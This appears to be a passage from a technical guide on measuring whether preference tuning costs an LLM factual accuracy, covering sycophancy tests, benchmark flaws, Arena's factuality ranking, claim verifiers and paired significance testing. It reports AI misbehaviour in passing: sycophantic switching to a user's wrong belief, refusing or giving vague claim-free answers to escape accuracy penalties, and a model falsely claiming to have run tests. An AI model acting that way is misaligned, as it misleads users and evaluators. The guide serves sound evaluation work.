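If the starting model's error rate rises from 20% to 30% when users state a wrong belief, and the tuned model's rises from 22% to 45%, tuning has added 13 points to the increase. Questions that a model gets wrong both with and without the stated belief add equally to its two error rates, so they don't affect the increase. Evaluators should also record which wrong answer the model gave, because only a switch to the user's answer is evidence of sycophancy.

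Refusals should be counted separately from errors. Ibrahim and colleagues left refusals out of the error rates, except on the conspiracy questions, where they counted a refusal as correct. A tuned model could therefore avoid disagreement by declining to answer without raising its error rate.

The test should also include some users who state a correct belief, since a model that contradicts everyone would otherwise get a perfect score. Some questions should include a neutral sentence of similar length, such as a remark about the weather, to show whether any added text causes errors. A team that needs to save computation can leave out statements about how much depends on the answer, because these did not change the gap between warm and original models in the Nature study.

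### How benchmarks stop working

A benchmark can only reveal a loss on questions whose answers could plausibly change. If the starting model scores 97%, most of the questions are so easy for it that moderate damage won't affect them. If it scores 5%, its score can barely fall. Questions that the model gets right half to four-fifths of the time can show both gains and losses.

The right difficulty depends on the model. In Google DeepMind's March 2026 comparison of six small models, scores on a multilingual version of MMLU all fell between 83.0% and 88.9%, while scores on SimpleQA Verified ranged from 5.5% to 43.3%. Filtering for difficulty can make a test useless for smaller teams. Cheng and colleagues kept only the memory questions that five strong open-weight models all failed, so anyone tuning one of those five should expect to start near zero. An older, easier set such as TriviaQA would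 reveal more about that model.

Wrong answer keys are common even in benchmarks that experts have checked. In SWE-bench Verified, a model writes code to solve real software problems, and the code has to pass a set of tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reports an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject working solutions. The best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and much of the apparent room for improvement wasn't real.

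OpenAI had encouraged developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but after a later audit it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted. A month later the corrected release, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42%. Hard questions are attractive because they leave room for scores to improve, but mistakes in their answer keys are also the most difficult to notice.

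Broken items distort a before-and-after comparison less than they distort a ranking. If a flawed test fails every solution, it fails both versions of the model, so it doesn't change the difference in how many tasks they solve. It does shrink the difference in their percentage scores, because the broken tasks still count toward the total. With 30% of tasks broken, a loss of 5 points on the valid tasks appears as a loss of 3.5. Checking for broken items by hand takes little work if it is limited to those on which the two versions' results differ, since only those items contribute to the difference.

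Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in training data, can distort the comparison in either direction. A model that has memorised an answer may keep giving it even after its general ability has declined. If the questions are in the tuning data, the tuned model scores higher than its ability warrants. Epoch AI suspects that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct is contaminated on SimpleQA Verified. FACTS keeps part of each test private, and Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, runs all the evaluations. A team that tunes its own model can at least search its preference data for the public test questions.

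The number of questions in a test limits how small a change it can detect. With 2,104 questions, the memory scores in FACTS have a 95% margin of error of about 2 points. A quarter as many questions would roughly double that margin.

### Remaining headroom on FACTS

FACTS combines four tests: answering from a document, from an image, from memory, and with a search engine. The overall score is the average of the four scores. The figures below, from December 2025, include those for the best and worst of the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested. Newer models may well score higher.

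| Model | Document | Image | Memory | Search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 61.8 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 25.7 | 58.6 | 75.3 | 53.6 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 52.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 41.8 | 43.2 | 62.4 | 49.4 |
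| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1 | 17.7 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 36.0 |

Even the best model failed on about three in ten questions overall and on more than half of the questions about images. The small models from March 2026 scored between 17.9% and 50.4% overall, so they have plenty of room to improve on FACTS.

An average of the four scores can hide a loss on one of them, so evaluators should read each score separately. Google DeepMind (2025) emphasised that Gemini 3 Pro had cut its predecessor's error rate by 55% on search and 35% on memory. However, its score on documents was 5.2 points lower than its predecessor's, a drop that the margins of about 2 points on each score would not easily explain. GPT-5.1 scored below GPT-5 on all four tests, although the gap on images is within the margins. These losses can't be attributed to preference tuning, because successive models differ in many other ways.

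The scores also depend on who runs the test and who judges it. Google DeepMind gives Gemini 3 Pro 70.5% in its own table, 1.7 points more than the paper reports. On the first version of the document test, the leading model in December 2024 scored 83.6%. The current version uses the same prompts with newer judges and a revised judging instruction, and its highest score is 74.2%. A team should therefore test both the starting model and the tuned one, with the same judge and settings, rather than take the "before" score from a leaderboard.

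### A small set for a limited budget

A team that can't afford a large suite can cover most of these losses with five tests.

| Test | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| 500 short factual questions, with and without the instruction to guess | Separates lost knowledge from a greater readiness to bluff |
| The same questions with an emotion, a wrong belief and both | Detects sycophancy and needs no new answer key |
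| A sample of MMLU, scored from the probabilities of the letters | Measures broad forgetting and calibration in a single quick pass |
| Mathematics problems of suitable difficulty | Detects weaker reasoning, and a program can check the answers |
| IFEval | Detects a favoured style that overrides the user's instructions |

The first two tests matter most because they measure free-text accuracy under the conditions in which the warm models did worst. They require 2,500 short answers from each model. SimpleQA Verified suits a strong model, and TriviaQA suits a small one. The MMLU sample helps explain a drop in free-text accuracy. If the MMLU score falls too, the model has probably lost factual knowledge. If only the free-text score falls, the tuning has more likely changed how the model answers.

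Any further tests should depend on what the assistant will be used for. If it will summarise contracts or medical records, FACTS Grounding is worth running even though it needs judges, because none of the five tests above checks a long answer for invented claims. A coding assistant should be tested on programming tasks, and a person should check the test cases wherever the starting and tuned models get different results.

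## Can preference and factual accuracy be scored on the same answers?

A tuned model may gain on Arena and lose on SimpleQA Verified because the two use different questions. Arena's visitors may have asked for recipes and cover letters, while the benchmark's questions were about dates and names. The model may have become better at recipes and worse at recalling dates, without any voter choosing a false answer over a true one. The format differs too. *RSI Arena* (2026), which compares benchmark results with human ratings of ten models, points out that most benchmarks test one skill in a fixed format, while people judge whole answers to their own questions.

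Evaluators can remove this uncertainty by labeling each pair of answers twice, once for the answer people prefer and once for the more accurate answer.

### Why voters can't supply both labels

Asking each voter to mark errors as well would be the cheapest method, but it may not measure accuracy separately, because people who like an answer tend to think it is correct. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) cites earlier work in which people's judgments of an answer's correctness agreed almost perfectly with their judgments of its overall quality.

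In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers rate the quality of 900 texts and a separate group mark errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The error labels were also unreliable. When the researchers paired an answer with the wrong question, workers marked more factual errors in it, although the mismatch doesn't make its statements false. The researchers also checked a sample of answers themselves and found that workers had missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. Truth labels therefore have to come from checking claims against evidence.

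Checking facts by hand works on a small scale. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked 50 responses from real conversations. Only 12 contained factual claims, and 9 of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user dismissed correct answers about vaccine safety as propaganda.

### Arena's factuality ranking

In July 2026, Arena automated this checking and added an optional factuality ranking to its text and search leaderboards. It works as follows:

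1. Arena draws a random sample of battles.
2. It splits each answer into atomic claims, which are statements that each contain one piece of information.
3. It discards claims that are subjective, ambiguous or impossible to check on the web. "The current president of the US is 82 years old" stays in, whether or not it is true. "The current president is doing a good job" goes out, and so do details of invented stories.
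4. A system of search agents looks up each remaining claim and gives a probability that it is true. Arena calibrates these probabilities against a set of verified human annotations.
5. Arena averages the probabilities for each answer and converts the gap between the two averages into a fractional vote, the "factuality battle".
6. It fits one Bradley–Terry model to the human votes and the factuality battles together.

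In step 5, if p_A and p_B are the average truth probabilities of the two answers, then

A's factuality result = σ((p_A − p_B) / T)

The constant T sets how large a gap counts as a clear win. With an invented T of 0.1, an answer averaging 85% against a rival's 93.5% gets 0.30 of a win, and the rival gets 0.70. For the final step, Arena chooses the scores that minimise

(1 − w) × preference loss + w × factuality loss

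plus a small penalty on extreme scores. The weight w is 25% by default, and users of the leaderboard cannot change it.

Arena has labelled over 2 million claims this way, from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. At least one answer contained a checkable claim in 76% of the text battles and 88% of the search battles. Text answers averaged 5 claims, of which 87% were true, and search answers averaged nearly 10, of which 89% were true. If errors were independent, about half of text answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim, as would more than two-thirds of search answers with ten. Real errors probably cluster in the same answers, which would make both shares smaller.

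As Arena raised the weight on factuality, OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok models rose or held steady, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply, and most open models also fell. Across all models, the preference and factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation. OpenAI was the only developer whose flagship models had improved steadily on both. Gemini 2.5 was still the most factual Gemini series, although voters preferred later ones. As with successive models on FACTS, these comparisons can't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

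Despite the weak correlation, voters do seem to respond to content. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) describes scoring Arena answers by the useful pieces of information they contain, and these scores correlated significantly with human votes. Voters may find it easier to notice whether an answer includes the information they wanted than whether it is true.

### Answers with no claims, and answers with many

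An answer can't contain a false claim if it contains no claims, so the treatment of such answers affects the ranking. Arena uses these rules:

| Checkable claims in the battle | Factuality result |
|---|---|
| Both answers have some | Fractional vote from the formula |
| Only one answer has some, and they are true overall | Tie |
| Only one answer has some, and they are false overall | Loss for that answer |
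| Neither answer has any | Battle left out of the factuality part |

An answer without claims therefore never loses on factuality. If the less accurate model in the example above stopped making checkable claims, every battle against the same rival would become a tie on factuality, and its result would rise from 0.30 to 0.50. Arena relies on human voters to penalize empty answers. They should penalize flat refusals, but they may be less likely to penalize an answer that is warm, fluent and vague. If a model lost factual knowledge during tuning and gave vaguer answers as a result, its combined score could rise if voters didn't mind.

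Other conventions for scoring answers without claims can give very different results. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used VeriScore, a claim-based score, and gave answers without claims zero precision (the share of claims that evidence supports). One of their models answered most general requests so briefly that there was nothing to check, and its average precision was 0.101. Leaving out the answers without claims raised the average to 0.781.

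A long answer has more chances to include a mistake, but Arena averages over claims, so an answer with 4 false claims out of 16 scores the same as one with 1 out of 4. Extra claims lower the score only if they are less accurate than the rest, as they may be when a model adds obscure details. Adding four true but irrelevant remarks to the shorter answer would raise its score from 75% to 87.5%. Amatya and colleagues found such filler in about two-fifths of long answers. When they removed the claims that another model judged irrelevant, precision fell by 4 to 15 points. They consider this drop an upper bound, because a human check showed that the filter had also removed many relevant claims.

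*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) explains that the accuracy score also depends on how a program splits a sentence into claims. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in physics in 1903 and chemistry in 1910" has one error, because the chemistry prize was in 1911. If the program extracts one claim for each prize, one of two claims is true, but if it puts the prizes and their years in separate claims, three of four are true.

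### VERIFY and FactBench

VERIFY, an earlier claim-checking system similar to Arena's, has a published comparison against human labels. Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, built it to use Llama 3 70B for every step except the web search. The model splits an answer into units, sorts them by type, and discards questions, instructions and disclaimers. It rewrites each remaining unit to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "she" with a name. VERIFY then searches Google in up to five rounds, with the model improving the query each time, and the model labels the unit supported, unsupported or undecidable. Arena's probabilities serve a similar purpose to the "undecidable" label, since a doubtful claim can get a middling value.

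To measure how badly a prompt leads models astray, VERIFY uses a hallucination score:

H = (unsupported + 0.5 × undecidable) / √(number of verifiable units)

The square root penalizes long answers more than short ones with the same error rate. An answer with 1 unsupported unit out of 4 scores 0.5, and one with 4 out of 16 scores 1.0. The FactBench benchmark consists of 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, selected because answers to them had high scores on this measure. These prompts are closer to everyday use than trivia questions, but they overrepresent requests that models handle badly. FactBench also has no human votes on the answers, so it can't show whether people prefer the false ones.

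The researchers compared VERIFY with three other checking methods. The table shows the percentage of supported claims on the hardest FactBench prompts.

| Model | FActScore | SAFE | Factcheck-GPT | VERIFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.1 | 67.4 | 87.4 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.5 | 64.7 | 84.1 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.3 | 65.8 | 82.8 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8 | 64.8 | 83.8 | 68.6 |

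The models are old, but the comparison of methods is still useful. GPT-4o's score varies by 30 points depending on the method, while models scored by the same method differ by at most 7 points. Llama 3.1 70B ranks first under FActScore and last under Factcheck-GPT. As with FACTS, scores are comparable only if they come from the same method.

Style can affect even these scores. Under VERIFY, Llama 3.1 405B had a relatively low share of unsupported units but the largest share of undecidable ones, mainly because it often used adjectives such as "solid" and "well-known". A checker can't confirm that a graphics card is "solid", so the model's precision fell below that of its smaller version. Tuning that makes a model more enthusiastic could lower its factuality score in the same way, without adding any false claims.

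### How often is the verifier wrong?

Arena's announcement describes how it calibrates the verifier but doesn't give an error rate. Calibration alone doesn't show that the verifier can tell true claims from false ones. A verifier that gave every claim the average of 87% would be perfectly calibrated, but every factuality battle would end in a tie.

Human checks suggest that systems similar to Arena's reject too many claims. Two members of Amatya and colleagues' team labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts, and VeriScore agreed with their consensus on 84%. On claims where the two people had agreed independently, VeriScore was correct for 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If Arena's system had the same error rates, about a third of the claims it counted as false would be true. Arena's system is different and uses several verifiers, so its error rate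 may well be lower.

Some errors come from the search, because a true claim for which it finds no evidence looks the same as a false one. When Amatya and colleagues checked claims in biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision dropped by about 20 points and the models' ranking changed. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that a system's accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when it was given the correct evidence instead of the evidence it had found.

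Other errors come from misreading the evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), ten models were given the same claims and evidence. Their accuracy ranged from 72% to 85% on FEVER, a set of claims written from Wikipedia, and from 48% to 72% on AVeriTeC, which uses real-world claims.

Random mistakes mostly cancel out over 130,000 battles. But a model that gives specific details about obscure subjects will make more true claims that the search can't confirm, so the ranking will underrate it.

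### What a 25% weight does

The effect of the weight is easiest to see with two models that meet only each other. Model A wins 55% of the human votes. Model B is more accurate, and A's average factuality result is 0.30. If each loss is an average over its own battles, the fitted win rate is the weighted average of the two figures:

A's combined win rate = (1 − w) × 0.55 + w × 0.30

| Factuality weight | A's combined win rate | A's lead in Arena points |
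|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.0% | 35 |
| 10% | 52.5% | 17 |
| 20% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 25% | 48.8% | −9 |
| 50% | 42.5% | −53 |
| 100% | 30.0% | −147 |

The order flips at a weight of 20%, so B leads narrowly at Arena's default of 25%. At 15%, A would still be ahead. The data don't determine which weight is correct, because that depends on how much a user minds being misinformed. Arena chose 25% so that an unfactual model would be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard". That is plausible near the top, where models are close together, but a model that won more than two-thirds of the votes, a lead of 120 points, would stay ahead of its rival at 25% even if it lost every factuality battle.

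The constant T also affects how much factuality counts. Arena sets it so that the factuality results vary as much as the human votes do. If the models became much closer in accuracy, T would shrink, and small gaps would still produce clear wins. The factuality score therefore ranks models by accuracy but doesn't show how far apart they are. An evaluator needs the plain percentage of true claims to see that.

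### Pedantry and missing context

The most common complaint about strict fact-checking is that it penalizes harmless imprecision. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) acknowledges this, calling its own verification "very pedantic" and accepting that it may not match what is most useful to people. Given a choice between a very informative answer that is 90% true and a very short one that is entirely true, Arena expects people to prefer the short one only when the stakes are extremely high.

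Another difficulty is that a verifier may rely on outdated sources. The same help page gives "The Eiffel Tower is 330 meters tall" as an example of incorrect information, but 330 metres has been the official height since engineers added a new antenna in 2022. Many older pages still give 324, and a strict verifier that found one of them would penalise a model for giving the current height.

Averaging also counts a slightly wrong height as heavily as a wrong dose of medicine. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) proposes metrics that account for each claim's importance. This would answer much of the complaint about pedantry, but someone has to decide which claims are important, and a model making that decision could introduce its own biases.

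A strict examiner is still useful where voters are too lenient. *DR-Arena* (2026), a test of AI research assistants, describes a case where people ranked Claude Opus above Perplexity's Sonar, while an automated examiner ranked them the other way round. The researchers read the comparisons and concluded that the examiner penalised invented details heavily, while people gave more weight to fluency and presentation.

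Claim-by-claim checking doesn't test reasoning. Every statement in an answer can be true while the conclusion doesn't follow from them, and advice can be unsuitable without containing a false sentence. This kind of checking also doesn't detect omissions, so an answer that correctly describes a drug's benefits but leaves out a dangerous interaction gets a perfect score. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that VERIFY measures neither completeness nor the logical connections between claims. Arena's method also leaves out claims about the conversation itself, such as a model's false statement that it has run some tests.

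### What the combined number leaves out

Labelling the same answers for both preference and accuracy shows how often people chose the less accurate one. Arena's combined score doesn't use this information. Its method adds the preference loss to the factuality loss, so shuffling the factuality results among all the battles between the same two models wouldn't change the scores.

Suppose a tuned model meets its starting model in 100 battles, wins 60 votes, and gives the more accurate answer in 40 battles. If it won all 40 of those battles, voters chose the less accurate answer 20 times. If it lost all 40, voters chose the less accurate answer every time. The combined score is the same in both cases, so a team checking its own tuning should keep the vote and accuracy labels for each battle and count the four combinations before calculating any overall score.

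## How do you run a paired evaluation and tell a real change from noise?

A paired evaluation gives the starting model and the tuned model the same questions and compares their results question by question. The comparison can mislead if the settings differ between runs, because a difference in scores may then come from the settings rather than the tuning. It can also mislead if random variation is large enough to look like a loss or hide a real one.

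### A protocol for a small team

1. Choose the benchmarks and the preference prompts. For each benchmark, set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss the team will tolerate. Write all of this down before scoring anything.
2. Fix the wording of the prompts, the sampling settings, the token limit and the chat template, which is the set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's answer.
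3. Run the starting model twice and compare the two runs with each other.
4. Score the starting model, several checkpoints (copies saved during tuning) and the final tuned model on the same items. Save every answer and mark as well as the averages.
5. Tune a control model on the same prompts with answers in a neutral style, like the "cold" models in the Nature study, and score it too.
6. Have an LLM judge compare the tuned model's answer to each prompt with the starting model's. Show it each pair in both orders, and count a tie if the two verdicts conflict.
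7. Report raw and style-controlled win rates beside the change on each benchmark, all with margins of error.

The settings in step 2 need care because tuning can change how they affect the score. In the legal experiment by Sahoo and Shenk, for example, the token limit may have cut off the trained model's longer answers. A team should set the limit well above the length of normal answers and record how often each model reaches it.

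Sampling can mislead in the other direction, by showing a gain when the model has learned nothing new. The invented model from the discussion of calibration gives the more probable of two answers a probability of 70%, and that answer is right 70% of the time. If the model samples its answers at random from these probabilities, it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If tuning then raises the more probable answer's probability to 90%, sampled accuracy rises to 66%. If the model always gave its more probable answer, it would score 70% both before and after tuning. The main test should use the settings that users will get, but a second run without random sampling shows whether an apparent gain is of this kind.

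A reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, needs testing with reasoning both on and off. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, the model's behaviour with reasoning on was indistinguishable from that of a model trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan measured traits such as self-interest, so the result may not carry over to factual accuracy, but the second run takes little extra work.

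Step 3 is a null test. The two runs should have nearly the same average, but individual answers will change. Kaplan cites a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which unchanged versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked the same questions again. If a team's starting model gives different results on 70 of 1,000 items from one run to the next, 70 changed results after tuning are no sign of harm unless losses outnumber gains.

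### A worked example

Suppose both models answer 1,000 benchmark items. The starting model gets 78.0% right and the tuned model 75.5%.

| | Tuned model right | Tuned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model right | 720 | 60 |
| Starting model wrong | 35 | 185 |

The whole loss comes from the 95 discordant items, which one model gets right and the other gets wrong. With b for the items that are newly wrong, c for those that are newly right and n for all items, the change is (c − b)/n, or −2.5 points. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in it, is

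paired standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives a standard error of √94.4 / 1,000, or 0.97 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from −4.4 to −0.6 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the loss. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a general version of the formula that also works for marks between 0 and 1.

An evaluator who treats the runs as independent would combine the two scores' separate standard errors and get 1.89 points. The interval would then run from −6.2 to 1.2, which includes zero, and the same data would seem to show nothing. That calculation allows for the possibility that one model drew easier questions than the other, which cannot happen when both answer the same ones. The benefit of pairing depends on how strongly the two models' marks correlate:

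paired variance = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × correlation × SE₁ × SE₂

Here SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. The correlation in the example is 0.74. Pairing is especially useful for comparing a tuned model with its starting model, because the two are usually very similar.

Published reports often give only the averages, which aren't enough to calculate b and c. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a rule of thumb for such cases, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. The paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. In the example, that would be 1.31 points, which is somewhat too large for two such similar models.

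McNemar's test answers the narrower question of whether accuracy changed at all. If tuning made no difference to accuracy, each discordant item would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 60 or more heads in 95 tosses is about 0.7%. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes this exact, one-sided form for checking whether a modified model is worse than the original. Counting equally lopsided gains as well doubles the figure to 1.4%, so a team should decide beforehand which version it will use. A common approximation, which *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) uses to compare two classifiers, is

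(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Its value here is 6.06, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

A small probability doesn't explain the loss. For the legal experiment, Sahoo and Shenk report a McNemar probability below 10⁻³⁶, although most of the losses were missing answers rather than wrong ones. Someone should therefore read the discordant items. The example has only 95, and a few can decide the result, since removing 7 of the 60 newly wrong items would bring zero into the interval. Whoever reads them should check the newly right items as strictly as the newly wrong ones, because correcting marking errors only among the losses would make the tuned model look better than it is. Preferably, they should not know which model wrote which answer.

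### The preference result

On a separate set of 500 prompts, suppose the judge prefers the tuned model's answer 290 times and the starting model's 210 times. The win rate is 58%, its standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 500), or 2.2 points, and the 95% interval is 53.7% to 62.3%. On the Arena scale the lead is

400 × log₁₀(0.58 / 0.42) = 56 points

with an interval from about 26 to 87. Unlike the benchmark loss, this gain is far too large to put down to chance.

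Ties make the interval slightly narrower. If a tie counts as half a win, 220 wins, 140 ties and 140 losses still give a 58% win rate, but the interval is 54.3% to 61.7%, because a tie's score of 0.5 is closer to the average than a win's 1 or a loss's 0. Showing each pair in both orders does not by itself narrow the interval. It produces 1,000 verdicts on 500 prompts, and an evaluator who counted them as 1,000 independent comparisons would report a standard error about 30% too small.

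The style-controlled win rate is harder to obtain from a small test. A regression can separate the effect of length from the effect of the model only if the tuned model's answers are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the starting model's. If they are always longer by about the same amount, the team can use an estimate of the length effect from a larger dataset. For example, if the tuned answers are half a standard deviation longer on average, applying Arena's 2024 estimate lowers the 58% win rate to about 55%, with an interval from 50.5% to 59.3%. The true uncertainty is larger, because Arena's estimate came from human voters and may not suit the team's judge.

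A judge's biases can distort a before-and-after comparison if tuning changes the features the judge is biased about, as preference tuning often does. For example, a judge that favours long answers will score the tuned model higher if tuning has made its answers longer. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases matter little in these comparisons because they affect both scores equally and cancel out, but this works only if tuning leaves those features alone. A null test won't reveal the problem because it compares two runs of one model, which have the same style.

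### How many items does it take?

Now suppose that 50 items were newly wrong and 40 newly right. Accuracy has fallen by 1.0 point, with an interval from −2.9 to 0.9. This result is compatible with no change, but also with a loss of nearly 3 points, so a report of "no significant loss" would not mean that tuning had left accuracy intact.

Before running a benchmark, a team can calculate whether it is large enough. Miller gives a formula for this, which for right-or-wrong marks becomes

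n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

Here d is the share of discordant items and δ is the true loss the team wants to detect. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 comes from the desired power, an 80% chance of detecting a loss that really exists. For a 1-point loss at the example's 9.5% rate of discordant items, the calculation is 7.85 × 0.0949 / 0.0001, or about 7,400 items.

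| True loss (points) | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 290 |
| 3 | 820 |
| 2 | 1,900 |
| 1 | 7,400 |
| 0.5 | 30,000 |

Detecting a loss half as large takes roughly four times as many items. With only 1,000 items, a real 1-point loss would reach significance about 18% of the time, and only when the measured loss was at least 1.9 points, nearly twice the true one. A small benchmark therefore misses most small losses and overestimates those it detects.

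### Setting the tolerable loss in advance

To show that tuning did no serious harm, a team needs a different test, called a non-inferiority test. The tuned model passes if the interval rules out any loss larger than the margin. Evaluators usually use a 90% interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the estimate. Only the lower end matters, so the test has a 5% chance of passing a model whose true loss equals the margin. The table applies a margin of 2 points to four invented results.

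| Items | Newly wrong | Newly right | Change (points) | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 35 | −2.5 | −4.1 to −0.9 | Accuracy fell, perhaps by more than the margin |
| 1,000 | 50 | 40 | −1.0 | −2.6 to 0.6 | Inconclusive |
| 5,000 | 255 | 200 | −1.1 | −1.8 to −0.4 | Accuracy fell, but by less than the margin |
| 5,000 | 230 | 200 | −0.6 | −1.3 to 0.1 | Any loss is smaller than the margin |

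The third model passes despite a statistically significant loss, while the second fails even though its loss isn't significant. If tuning leaves true accuracy unchanged and 9.5% of items are discordant, the evaluation needs about 1,500 items to give a model an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point margin, and about 5,900 with a 1-point margin.

The right margin depends on how the model will be used, so statistics can't determine it. A loss of 2 points means 20 more wrong answers in every 1,000 questions, which may be acceptable in a writing assistant but not in one that answers questions about medicines. The team has to choose the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone who had seen the first row of the table could decide that 5 points was reasonable, and almost any result passes if the margin is generous enough.

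Kaplan followed this procedure in an earlier study of methods for running models more cheaply, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026). The study counted a modified model as equivalent to the original only if the 90% interval for the change in its rating lay between −0.3 and +0.3 points. It included two versions that Kaplan knew to be damaged, with written predictions of how far their ratings would fall. The test ranked both correctly, but their losses were about twice as large as predicted. A team tuning for preference could run the same check with a checkpoint that it had deliberately trained for too long. If the benchmarks can't detect the damage in that checkpoint, finding no damage in the real model is only weak evidence that it has none.

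### Repeated answers and related questions

Some of the variation comes from the choice of questions and some from the model's random choices when it answers them. Wang calls these data noise and prediction noise. Asking each question several times and averaging the marks reduces the second kind only:

variance of the change = (data variance + prediction variance / K) / n

K is the number of answers per question from each model, and the prediction variance covers both models. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a gap of 11 points to be significant. Pairing alone or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

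Averaging several answers per question helps most when data noise is small. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, Wang found that the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from random answers. If the ratio is exactly half in the worked example, the smallest loss that 1,000 questions can detect with 80% power falls from 2.7 points with one answer per question to 1.6 with five and 1.2 with unlimited answers. For the same total number of answers, adding new questions always reduces the error at least as much as repeating old ones, so repetition makes sense mainly when a team has run out of good questions.

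Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, even though this seems to take less computation than repeating each question. In one of his examples, the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. At zero temperature, each chance becomes either 0% or 100%. This removes the randomness in the model's answers but triples the variance between questions, which repeating the questions can't remove.

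Related questions cause the opposite problem by making a test look more precise than it is. If a benchmark has ten questions about the same passage, a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong. Calculating the standard error from groups (clusters) of related questions, instead of from single questions, corrects for this. When Miller did this for the reading test DROP, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. For MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, it nearly doubled.

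The test with emotions and wrong beliefs also has this structure, because each factual question appears in four versions. Five hundred questions in four versions are 500 clusters, not 2,000 independent items. Kaplan treated six wordings of each question as one unit for the same reason. If the 1,000 items in the worked example were 250 questions in four versions, then in the worst case, where all versions of a question change together, the standard error would double to 1.94 points and the interval would run from −6.3 to 1.3.

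Kaplan also cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If the 0.97 in the example were even 40% too small, the correct standard error would be 1.62 and the interval would include zero again. Pairing should remove some of the error that these pipelines overlook, because both models get the same prompts. But if a loss is only just significant, it is worth running the evaluation again with differently worded instructions.

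### Several benchmarks at once

Each extra benchmark adds another chance of a false alarm. If tuning changes nothing and a team runs ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one shows a significant change is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With five benchmarks the threshold becomes 1%, which the worked example passes in a one-sided test (p = 0.7%) but not in a two-sided test (p = 1.4%).

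Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest probability with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first probability above its threshold. Any such correction makes real losses harder to detect, so a team worried about harm should still test more items when a loss is significant only before correction.

The team doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons if it will release the model only when it passes the non-inferiority test on every benchmark, because a lucky pass on one can't make up for a failure on another. But good models will often fail at least one test. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 33% chance of passing them all. Each test therefore needs enough examples to give a harmless change a much better than 80% chance of passing.

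Averaging the benchmarks into one number avoids multiple testing but may hide a loss on one of them. In a preliminary run across seven traits, Kaplan found clear shifts in two, while the overall score did not change. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two traits and reported only the results from the new questions. Likewise, if one of ten benchmarks shows an unexpected loss, testing on new items of the same kind can show whether the loss is real, without the bias of having picked the worst result.

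### Following both scores during training

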